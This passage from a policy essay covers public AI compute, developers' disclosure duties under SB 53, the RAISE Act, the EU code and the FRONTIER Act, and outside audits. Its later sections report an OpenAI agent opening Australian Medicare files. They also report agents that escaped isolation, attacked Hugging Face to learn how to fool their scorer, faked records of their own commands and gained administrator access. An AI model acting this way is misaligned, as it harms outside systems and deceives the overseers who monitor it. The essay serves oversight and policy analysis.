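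Electricity demand is a weaker objection to current public machines than to more ambitious ones. The Oak Ridge machine needs about 40 megawatts, while Colossus needed 300 in early 2025 and New Carlisle has a capacity of more than 1,000. Marciniak describes how data centres have grown faster than the grid in parts of London, where their demand for electricity has contributed to delays in building homes. Ohio now has special tariffs that make data centres carry more of the financial risk of new power lines and plants. A public cluster as large as a private one would strain the grid just as much, so its operator should pay those costs too.

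Politicians may also spread the money across too many sites. NSF has about $100 million for regional AI centres and expects to make about ten awards, with no more than one for each state or group of states. The average award, about $10 million, would buy fewer than 300 chips at Colossus's hardware cost of $35,000 per chip, even if nothing went on staff, buildings or electricity. Regional centres may be good for teaching students, and local staff can help people who have never used a supercomputer, but one site with ten times the money would be better for large experiments.

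Officials who decide who gets computing time could refuse their critics, just as they could keep critics off the White House's list of trusted partners. This would be worse than waste. Scientific reviewers, published criteria and written reasons would make it harder. So would funding that Congress has guaranteed for several years, because an agency that depends on the White House's goodwill has a reason to favour projects the White House likes. In July 2026 the administration pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science, even though total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Researchers whose work does not use AI may therefore lose funding.

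The remaining worry is that public compute could help spread dangerous AI capabilities. Current allocations are far too small to train a frontier model from scratch, but retraining an existing model takes much less compute. A team could use a modest allocation to remove an open-weight model's safeguards or make it better at hacking. Someone who wanted to do this secretly would probably rent chips elsewhere, since applicants to a public programme have to say who they are and what they are doing. The operator should still scrutinise projects on weapons or hacking more closely, and watch for users who run something other than what they proposed.

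Public computing would become more dangerous if it grew as powerful as its supporters hope. Konwinski wants a research commons in which leading scientists from universities and industry would share frontier-scale compute and modern models outside the large companies. He concedes that it could not match the biggest developers' budgets, but thinks that having fewer resources could push researchers towards methods those developers overlook. Such a commons would be one more place where a dangerous model might emerge, and if it published everything it made, any dangerous capability would be available to everyone. It could reduce this risk by deciding before each large training run who may have the weights, and by letting outside reviewers test the model before publication. That would make it less open than Konwinski's comparison with the early internet suggests, but researchers could still study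 its models without working for a company.

### Vouchers, price rules and competition law

Governments could use vouchers to help small users without owning any machines. A researcher chooses a cloud provider and the government pays part of the bill, much as in India. Vouchers are quick to set up and let people choose the chips that suit their work. However, when providers have no spare chips, vouchers give users more money to bid for the same supply, so some of the benefit goes to the providers as higher prices. The providers also still own the machines and can close a user's account.

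A price cap would stop prices from rising but would not end the shortage. The provider would still have to choose who got chips at the capped price, and would probably prefer its largest customers. A rule against discrimination seems more useful. It would require a cloud company to offer outside developers the same terms as comparable customers, including its own AI laboratory. The rule would be difficult to enforce, since a company can favour its laboratory with earlier access to new chips or better technical support as well as lower prices.

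Competition law can address dependence between companies more directly. Authorities could block a merger, or forbid a cloud company from demanding exclusive use of its chips in return for an investment. They should be careful about judging the market from ownership figures alone, because companies that compete in one market often supply each other in another. SpaceX, for example, now rents part of its computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google, which gives those developers another supplier but also gives SpaceX influence over two rivals.

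None of this would give a university the computers to check a company's claims. Marciniak concludes that competition law is necessary but must be combined with public research capacity, systems that let customers switch providers, and a way to challenge providers' decisions. That seems right, since the measures help different people. Competition law and fair cloud terms would probably do more to keep several frontier developers in business than any public cluster of the present size. Public machines and vouchers are a better use of government money when the aim is independent research.

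### A share for each person or country

Some proposals would distribute compute as a kind of income. In 2024 Sam Altman suggested "universal basic compute", under which each person would receive a share of a future AI model's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. The idea assumes that access to AI will one day be worth more than a cash payment, or at least that it will be the main source of wealth.

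An equal division of today's chips would not give anyone much. Google's five million H100-equivalents were about a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025, so the world had about 20 million, or one for every 410 people. Each person's share would be three and a half minutes of one chip a day, or 21 hours a year. That is enough to ask a chatbot many questions, but far too little to train a model or run a team of agents.

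Small shares could still add up. A trade union with a million members could pool their shares and use more than 2,000 chips all year, nearly half as many as Isambard-AI has. If people could sell their shares, many would, and companies would end up with most of the chips again. Russia had this problem in the 1990s, when it gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies and many people sold them cheaply. A ban on sales would prevent this but leave many shares unused. One compromise would let people lend their shares to a group for a limited time and take them back if they disliked what the group did.

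Dividing compute among countries by population would change much more. The United States, with about 4% of the world's people, would have about 800,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what OpenAI alone was using in December 2025. India would have about 3.6 million, compared with the 38,000 chips in its public programme. American companies paid for most of these chips, and they and their government have little apparent reason to agree to this division. A tax or a requirement to set aside a small part of new capacity for other countries would be more realistic, though the US government would still have to accept it.

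The United States has already tried to restrict how many chips other countries get. In January 2025 it issued a framework that set conditions on chip exports to countries that were not close allies, and withdrew it that May. Pilz and colleagues point out that American control of chip production would let Washington cut off foreign projects that threatened its lead. A country would face this risk whether it rented computing power or built its own cluster. If it had built its own, it could keep using the chips it had, but might be unable to replace them.

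Countries can share computing power without a worldwide agreement. The EU's joint supercomputing body already divides time on its machines partly according to who paid for them. A similar group could include countries outside Europe and reserve some time for members too poor to contribute. A host government could seize the machines or stop other members from using them. If the machines were spread across several countries, no single host could shut out the rest, though members would need to keep copies of their models and data at more than one site. Using several sites would also cost more, and large training runs are harder to divide among distant sites than ordinary inference is.

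## What developers must disclose

Public compute costs billions, but developers could share some of the knowledge that outsiders lack at almost no expense. For example, a one-page notice would have been enough to warn the hypothetical cyber-defence agency about the developer's strongest model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written by experts whom Governor Newsom asked for advice, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry. It recommended that policymakers require developers to publish information about their systems, and that independent parties check it.

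### Five kinds of information

Forethought wants developers to share what their models can do, how people use them, how the models are meant to behave, what safeguards exist against a coup, and how large the developers think the risk of a coup is. Ideally all of this would be public. Where publication would endanger national security, help someone misuse a model or expose trade secrets, developers should still give the full version to many of their employees, officials in the executive branch, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as auditors and government testing institutes. Auditors would check whether each redaction was justified.

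Outsiders have time to prepare if they learn early what a model can do. Suppose a developer discovers in March that its newest internal model can break into a common brand of hospital equipment, and plans to release the model in September. If it announces the finding in March, hospitals can disconnect the equipment from the internet while the manufacturer looks for the flaws. The public needs to know how capable the model is and when it reached that level. Only the manufacturer, the national cybersecurity agency and a testing institute such as AISI need to know which flaws the model found. Forethought includes internally deployed models in its disclosure proposal because they may carry out the research behind the next generation, and a plotter could introduce a secret loyalty during that research.

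A record of who uses AI, for what, and with how much compute is the most direct way to notice a plot, because plotters have to run models. If a tenth of a developer's inference went to a project that the board had never approved, an auditor could ask who ordered it. For sensitive work, such as AI research and military projects, Forethought proposes showing the full record to trusted outsiders and publishing a redacted version. For military projects, those outsiders should include legislators from more than one party who have security clearance, because otherwise the officials running a project might be the only people who could read its record.

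These records would have to be detailed. Epoch AI estimates that 1% of the computing power OpenAI was using in December 2025 was equivalent to about 17,000 H100 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would take about 170 days to train a model that reached SB 53's threshold. A public breakdown with 1% labelled "other" could therefore hide the training of a frontier model. Broad shares for research, products and government customers may be enough for the public, but auditors would need records for each project.

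Forethought thinks users should always be able to see the model specification of any AI system they use. A ministry could then check whether a system is supposed to refuse an illegal order from the minister, and test it with such an order. A secret loyalty would not appear in the specification, but having written rules lets testers show when the model has broken one. Forethought also wants developers to publish how well their models follow their specifications. For models that do AI research or military work, several outside parties would get the full specification and the public would get a redacted version. Auditors should especially see the sentence that says who can override the rules, because someone plotting to seize power would most want to redact it.

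Descriptions of safeguards let outsiders compare developers and look for gaps. If one company requires two people to approve any change to a model's training and another lets its chief executive make changes alone, the second company's customers and regulators can ask why. The public version could name each safeguard and its purpose. Exact settings, such as the pattern of requests that sets off an alarm, would help people evade the safeguards, so developers should share them only with auditors, a government institute and the staff who need them.

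A risk assessment explains why a developer believes its safeguards are good enough for what its models can do. Outsiders can challenge its assumptions, such as a claim that nobody could steal the weights, and re-examine them after an accident. Forethought proposes that developers assess the risk of a coup specifically and publish a redacted version. The full version might describe the easiest way to take over the company's systems, so it should go to expert bodies and a few legislators from each party. Sharing it only with the head of state's office would give that information to one of the people best placed to use it in a coup.

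### Three sets of rules and a federal bill

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York amended the RAISE Act to follow it closely. The EU's AI Act covers more models but keeps more of the information confidential. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria and explains how they identify and manage severe risks from their models. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives, borrows heavily from the state laws.

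| Rules | Who is covered | What the public sees | What only an authority sees | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), in force | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
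| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports and a statement of ownership, among other filings | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, in force | Developers of general-purpose models, with the strictest duties above 10^25 operations | Summary of training data and, where needed, summaries of safety documents | Technical documentation, full safety framework and model reports | Without undue delay, which the code sets at 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
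| FRONTIER Act (US), bill of July 2026 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with more duties for those that spend at least $1 billion on AI in three years | Safety framework, a report on each new model and a redacted audit | Incident reports, unredacted copies and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | 72 hours, or 24 hours to the police if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation per day |

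The penalties differ enormously. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a single $1 million fine under SB 53 is a trivial 0.005% of revenue, though the law may still influence the company through its reputation. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million, and a violation of the FRONTIER Act that lasted a year could cost it $365 million.

All four sets of rules require developers to disclose something about capabilities, safeguards and risk. In California, a public report on a model is due when the developer releases it. While the model stays inside the company, the public sees only the developer's general framework, and the state receives a summary of the risk assessment. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer postpone the public report if it released a model under a duty of confidentiality for security reasons, as long as the federal government received the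 report. A programme for vetted users, such as Glasswing, might qualify, and the public could then wait months for information that dozens of companies already had.

The safeguards and assessments in these rules concern disasters such as mass casualties, and none of the rules specifically requires a developer to assess whether its own leaders could use a model to seize power. The EU code requires all signatories to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. Both the FRONTIER Act and SB 53 exclude the lawful activity of the federal government.

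Among these rules, only the EU code calls for a model specification, which the developer gives to the AI Office rather than the public. The two state laws require developers to disclose a model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, but developers can do so without revealing whose instructions the model follows.

Legislators have most neglected the kind of disclosure that would be most useful for detecting a coup. No law yet requires a developer to report who is using its models inside the company, for what and with how much compute. The EU rules come closest. Developers must document the compute they used to train a model, and signatories to the code describe how they have used that model to develop other models, but neither duty includes a breakdown by user or project.

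### The FRONTIER Act and the state laws

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum standards for safety frameworks and receive most of the confidential reports. SB 53 lets a company publish redacted documents and keep the unredacted versions in its own files. The FRONTIER Act would make the company send the unredacted versions to the Under Secretary and explain publicly what it had removed.

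The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and answers to the president, so the full versions would go mainly to the executive. Starting in 2028, Congress would get a yearly report on incidents that leaves out company names. Forethought's proposal would give legislators much more, by showing the full versions to members of all major parties. State attorneys general could ask for the incident reports and the summaries of internal risks. The president cannot dismiss them, so they would be a more independent check than another federal agency.

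State attorneys general who had opted in could also sue a developer that broke the disclosure rules. But if the federal government sued over the same violations, the court would have to suspend the state's case. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore delay a stronger state case by bringing a weak one of its own. The state could resume its case if a court dismissed the federal one without deciding it.

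The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, including its use inside the company, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, the developer could demand a hearing and go to court, and Congress would receive every order. These safeguards are much better than those for the letter that cut off Mythos 5 in June. But they might not have prevented that letter, which relied on export controls, because the bill requires the new procedure only for orders based on imminent catastrophic risk.

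The most disputed part of the bill is its override of state laws. As introduced, section 9 would stop states from setting new requirements for AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as targets. States could still protect children, set rules for their own purchases, and regulate the companies and people who use AI.

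An earlier draft, which Obernolte and Trahan proposed in June, went further. It would have blocked state laws on how developers build AI models, for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The block would have covered a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A group of 203 lawmakers from 42 states objected that technology companies would use the clause to get state measures struck down in court. One of them, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July bill's override of state laws is narrower, but Trahan's summary gives no end date for it.

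Companies prefer one national rule because differences between states cost them money. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that conflicting rules burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC replied that Congress could make the rules consistent by matching the strongest state protections.

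The July bill is stronger than SB 53 in several respects, with a shorter incident deadline, larger penalties and compulsory audits. But the states acted while Congress did not, and a permanent override of state laws would stop them from responding if a future administration didn't enforce the federal rules or a new danger appeared. The federal government has also opposed state disclosure laws without offering a replacement. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that Fiefia's bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

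Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she released an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so that states could keep more protective laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. This is not always obvious, since a state might require reports within 24 hours but define incidents more narrowly than the federal government does. The simplest solution would be to compare the laws duty by duty and apply the stricter version of each.

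The rewritten bill would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Depending on the wording, the bill could become the first American law to make developers reveal part of how they use AI internally.

At the start of December 2026, however, the FRONTIER Act was still a bill. The House had referred it to two committees in July (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, but he had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she had not released their full text. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Frank Pallone is in line to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee,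 which has main responsibility for the bill (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Democrats could pass Trahan's version in the House without Republican support, but they would need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and the president could veto it.

### One incident and its deadlines

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after learning of it and 72 to 101 days after the agent opened the files.

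If these laws had required OpenAI to tell Australia, it would have missed the 72-hour deadline in the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act whichever day in August it found out, because the latest possible deadline was 3 September. It would have met SB 53's 15-day deadline only if it had found out on or after 26 August.

None of these laws would clearly have required OpenAI to report the incident to Australia. The RAISE Act was not yet in effect. SB 53 covers four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with model weights that injures or kills someone, harm from a catastrophe, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Opening government files does not fit any of these unless the agent also deceived OpenAI in that way. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but even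 if this incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to Brussels, not Australia.

The FRONTIER Act's definition is broader and includes any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The bill does not define loss of control, but an agent that opened the files against OpenAI's instructions might qualify. OpenAI would then have had to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours. But the bill would not have required either of them to tell Australia, whose officials were best able to check what else the agent had opened and to close the gap. A better rule would require the developer to notify the owner of the affected system at the same time as the regulator.

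Shorter deadlines would not have reduced the longest delay, because all of these deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI took at least a month to find out, and perhaps almost three. A company that rarely reviews what its agents do can comply with a 72-hour rule and still report months late. The rules could require developers to keep records of agents' actions outside the company and review them within a set period, such as a week.

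### How much companies disclose now

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building a model, its capabilities and its use. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 in the previous edition. The researchers had revised the indicators and scored a different group of companies, so the fall does not prove that companies became more secretive. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effects of that use.

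IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but IBM does not compete at the frontier, so it has fewer secrets that a rival would want. The scores of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI better indicate what frontier developers disclose voluntarily.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each score with a quotation from the framework and their reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

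A low percentage partly reflects a demanding standard, because aviation has had decades to develop its rules. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated that a company matching the best of the 12 companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median was 20%. For risk analysis, the combined best practices would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

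All 12 companies' frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most avoided firm commitments on major decisions such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". They often left unclear who would make the final decision. Seven companies scored zero on using internal auditors. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

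Both exercises score what companies write, which may differ from what they do. A company could score well by publishing a detailed plan that its staff ignored, or score badly despite taking precautions it never described. Judging a framework also involves opinion, and Stelling and colleagues gave credit for making a commitment without judging its quality. Most of the documents they scored date from before SB 53 took effect, so the scores are best seen as a baseline for measuring whether the law improves disclosure.

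### The costs of disclosure

Information about compute and new capabilities can reveal a company's plans. If a developer reported that it had moved half its research compute to robotics, its competitors would learn its strategy. The usual answer is redaction, which SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both allow for trade secrets. But a company might call anything embarrassing a trade secret, so somebody outside the company should read the unredacted report. Much commercial information also loses its value with time, so a developer could give auditors its current figures for internal compute and publish them a year later.

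Disclosure could also help attackers. An account of how a model designs a pathogen is close to a set of instructions, and thieves could learn where to begin from a detailed description of a company's security. Developers can usually avoid this by publishing the level of a capability without the method. Collecting the unredacted versions in one place creates a different risk, because a spy who broke into the Under Secretary's office could read every developer's secrets. The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to restrict access to incident and risk reports to staff who need them. Letting officials inspect the most sensitive documents only on the developer's premises would be safer still. The bill already allows developers to require this of their auditors.

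News of a breakthrough may speed up rivals. If a developer announced that its internal model could do most of its AI research, others would know that the goal was achievable and might cut their safety work to catch up. Foreign governments might react similarly. Secrecy does not reliably prevent this, since employees change jobs and companies boast to investors. Rivals left guessing may also overestimate how far behind they are. Still, immediate publication seems unwise for this capability. The developer could tell auditors, legislators and government institutes at once, and publish after they had time to respond. Setting a fixed publication date would keep the delay from becoming permanent.

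Comparison between companies can also lower standards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies judge the risk from their models relative to what competitors have released. If one company discloses that it has dropped a safeguard, another might treat that as permission to do the same. Minimum standards would prevent this better than secrecy, because companies could still drop safeguards in secret.

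Compliance costs are a more familiar objection, and they can favour large firms that already have lawyers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by Schruers's trade group that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue that the group, on its own assumptions, expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which legislatures passed 131 in 2025. It is therefore weak evidence of what disclosure rules would cost a handful of frontier developers.

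Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that its thresholds protect small companies. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says that linking the rules to research spending lets smaller innovators get on with their work. The bill's heavier duties begin when a developer has spent $1 billion on AI in three years. If compliance took 20 employees who each cost $300,000 a year, it would cost $18 million over those three years, less than 2% of the $1 billion. A smaller company that trained a model above 10^26 operations would still have to report on the model and disclose incidents, but would not need a published framework or an annual audit.

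A fixed threshold may eventually miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to update thresholds and, if necessary, change what they measure. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to change the law to cover a dangerous model just below a threshold.

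The last drawback is that companies may write less once their statements carry penalties. SB 53 fines a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise as little as possible. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to pause training when a model reaches a stated test score. The law cannot fully explain the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found, since companies wrote most of these frameworks before it took effect, but it gives them little reason to be more precise.

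Under the FRONTIER Act, a false statement in a model report would break the rule only if the developer made it knowingly, and statements that were reasonable and made in good faith would be exempt. This would make it safer for developers to give frank estimates of risk that might prove wrong, but it would not make them promise anything specific.

A regulator can penalize a company for leaving out a safety commitment, as well as for breaking one, only if the rules set minimum contents for what the company discloses. The FRONTIER Act would require the regulator to set them within 180 days of the act becoming law. The rules could demand a measurable threshold for each danger, the name of the person who decides whether to stop, and the action that follows if the model crosses the threshold. The 54% score for combined best practices suggests that regulators could demand much more than companies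 now offer while requiring only practices that at least one company has tried.

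## Outside checks on what developers disclose

A rule that requires a measurable danger threshold still lets the developer report whether its own model has crossed it. The developer usually also chooses the tests, the wording and the redactions. Suppose a company reports that its new model gave people "no significant help" in making a pathogen. Someone who has only the report can't tell whether the company stopped testing early or left out a worse result. Nor can they tell whether it tested a version that refused most dangerous questions, in which case the result would be little help in judging what a thief could do after removing the safeguards.

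In mid-2026 the law firm Akerman pointed out that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that developers follow their own safety frameworks. Illinois has since become the first state to require outside audits. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes this requirement as part of a broader shift from self-reporting to independent verification.

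### An audit from start to finish

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The state House had passed it by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law resembles those in California and New York but adds an annual audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audit requirement covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and begins on 1 January 2028.

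Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer appoints the auditor and may pay it. The payment can't depend on the audit's result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. This access may be enough to check paperwork, but to check the claim about pathogens, the auditor would also need to run the model with and without its safeguards, read the logs of the original tests and the code that scored them, and question the staff who ran them.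 The act's audit provisions don't mention running a model or interviewing staff, so a developer might argue that it doesn't have to allow either.

The auditor's report covers whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It also describes the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a copy that it has redacted itself. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. Forethought wanted auditors to check that each redaction was justified, but the act does not require them to.

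An auditor can recommend changes but can't order them or delay a model's release. The act provides for civil penalties but does not let private citizens sue.

Auditors check whether the developer has met the act's requirements. Because those requirements let the company decide most of what goes into its safety framework, a vague framework could pass easily. Auditors also have no specific duty to examine who used a model inside the company and for what, so they could miss the records most likely to expose preparations for a coup.

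### Which checks are enforceable

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws meant to increase the supply of trustworthy auditors. SB 813 requires the state to set up a system to approve independent verification organisations, which would assess AI models and their safeguards, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Neither law appears to require developers to hire an auditor. Most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after they are signed, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), but the state will need time after that to approve verification organisations.

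Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could notice a problem as it happens, while an annual auditor might read about it months later. However, the company can ask them to leave, and their warnings will reach the public only if the terms of their access let them publish.

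According to CNA (2026), the six companies that signed the White House Accord of 29 September each agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the same date. The auditor may therefore be hired a month before the standards it is supposed to check are in place. Its reports go to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), although Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring note that the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards together may raise antitrust concerns.

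Developers that sign the EU's code of practice already promise to give independent evaluators enough access, information, time and resources. Where appropriate, that access includes versions of a model without safeguards. But the code doesn't define how much access is enough.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider | Who sees the findings | Can a government enforce it? | Status in early December 2026 |
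|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | The public and state officials, with redactions | Yes, through civil penalties | Signed, with audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | State approves or registers candidates | Depends on the assessment | No apparent duty to hire an auditor | Signed |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Depends on terms not yet clear | No | Pledged, but unclear whether any have started |
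| White House Accord | Developer | A committee of the company's board | No | Auditors due by 31 December |
| EU code of practice | Developer | The AI Office, with public summaries where needed | Yes, through the EU's AI Act | In force |

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, can investigate a company without its consent. The law firm Baker Botts expects the agency's current investigation of several AI companies to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The agency is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, so it might act against a company that publicly promised an audit and then faked it, even though the accord itself is voluntary.

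### METR inside OpenAI

The most detailed outside check so far followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

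OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI asked to add. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and how they reasoned, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether the test had contributed to the attack. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. Around 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to fool the program that scored them. METR concluded that the attack was mainly intended to learn how this program worked, not to steal the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had successfully faked records of some of their own commands, though only on a small scale.

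For a planned two-day visit to OpenAI, METR received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a much fuller set of 1,196. To test whether anything important was still missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board.

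The extra visits changed METR's understanding of what had happened. The researchers had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and usually referred to one that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. If they had stopped after two days, they might have misunderstood how the agents organised themselves.

METR also needed a lot of inference, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. If the 1,300 or so transcripts averaged five million tokens, a model would have needed nearly three hours to read them all once at the rate limit OpenAI first set, and about 16 minutes at the limit on the last visit. OpenAI raised the limit at METR's request, but a less helpful developer could slow an audit by refusing.

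GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. It made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. METR saw no specific case of the model lying, but could not rule it out. An auditor with its own computers could avoid this problem by using another company's model, if the developer allowed confidential records to be analysed that way.

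### What METR could not establish

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they kept breaking into the company's own systems after 13 July, but METR could not investigate either. METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the planned repairs, so it can't tell the public whether a similar attack is now less likely.

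OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so METR could not run it or repeat the test with different instructions to see what would have prevented the attack. METR also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so it had to ask for data and rely on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were complete and unaltered. It saw no sign of redaction. But by 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that agents deleted or changed anything important, but can't rule it out.

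OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of METR's terms. METR gave OpenAI more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained. METR handled this well by stating at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Illinois could require the same statement from its auditors, which would let readers judge the redactions without revealing secrets.

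A commenter on the report's LessWrong page, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, thought these terms were far too restrictive. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when investigating American plane crashes, with a law to compel companies if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

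A compulsory investigation would be most useful when a company has something to hide. OpenAI was unusually cooperative, and Hugging Face had already made the attack public. A company that discovered a secret loyalty in its model, perhaps one its chief executive had ordered, would be unlikely to invite METR to investigate.

### Deeper access creates new risks

Developers have a real reason to limit auditors' access. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites this as an example of how research access can lead to an accidental leak. The report, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had support from Google.

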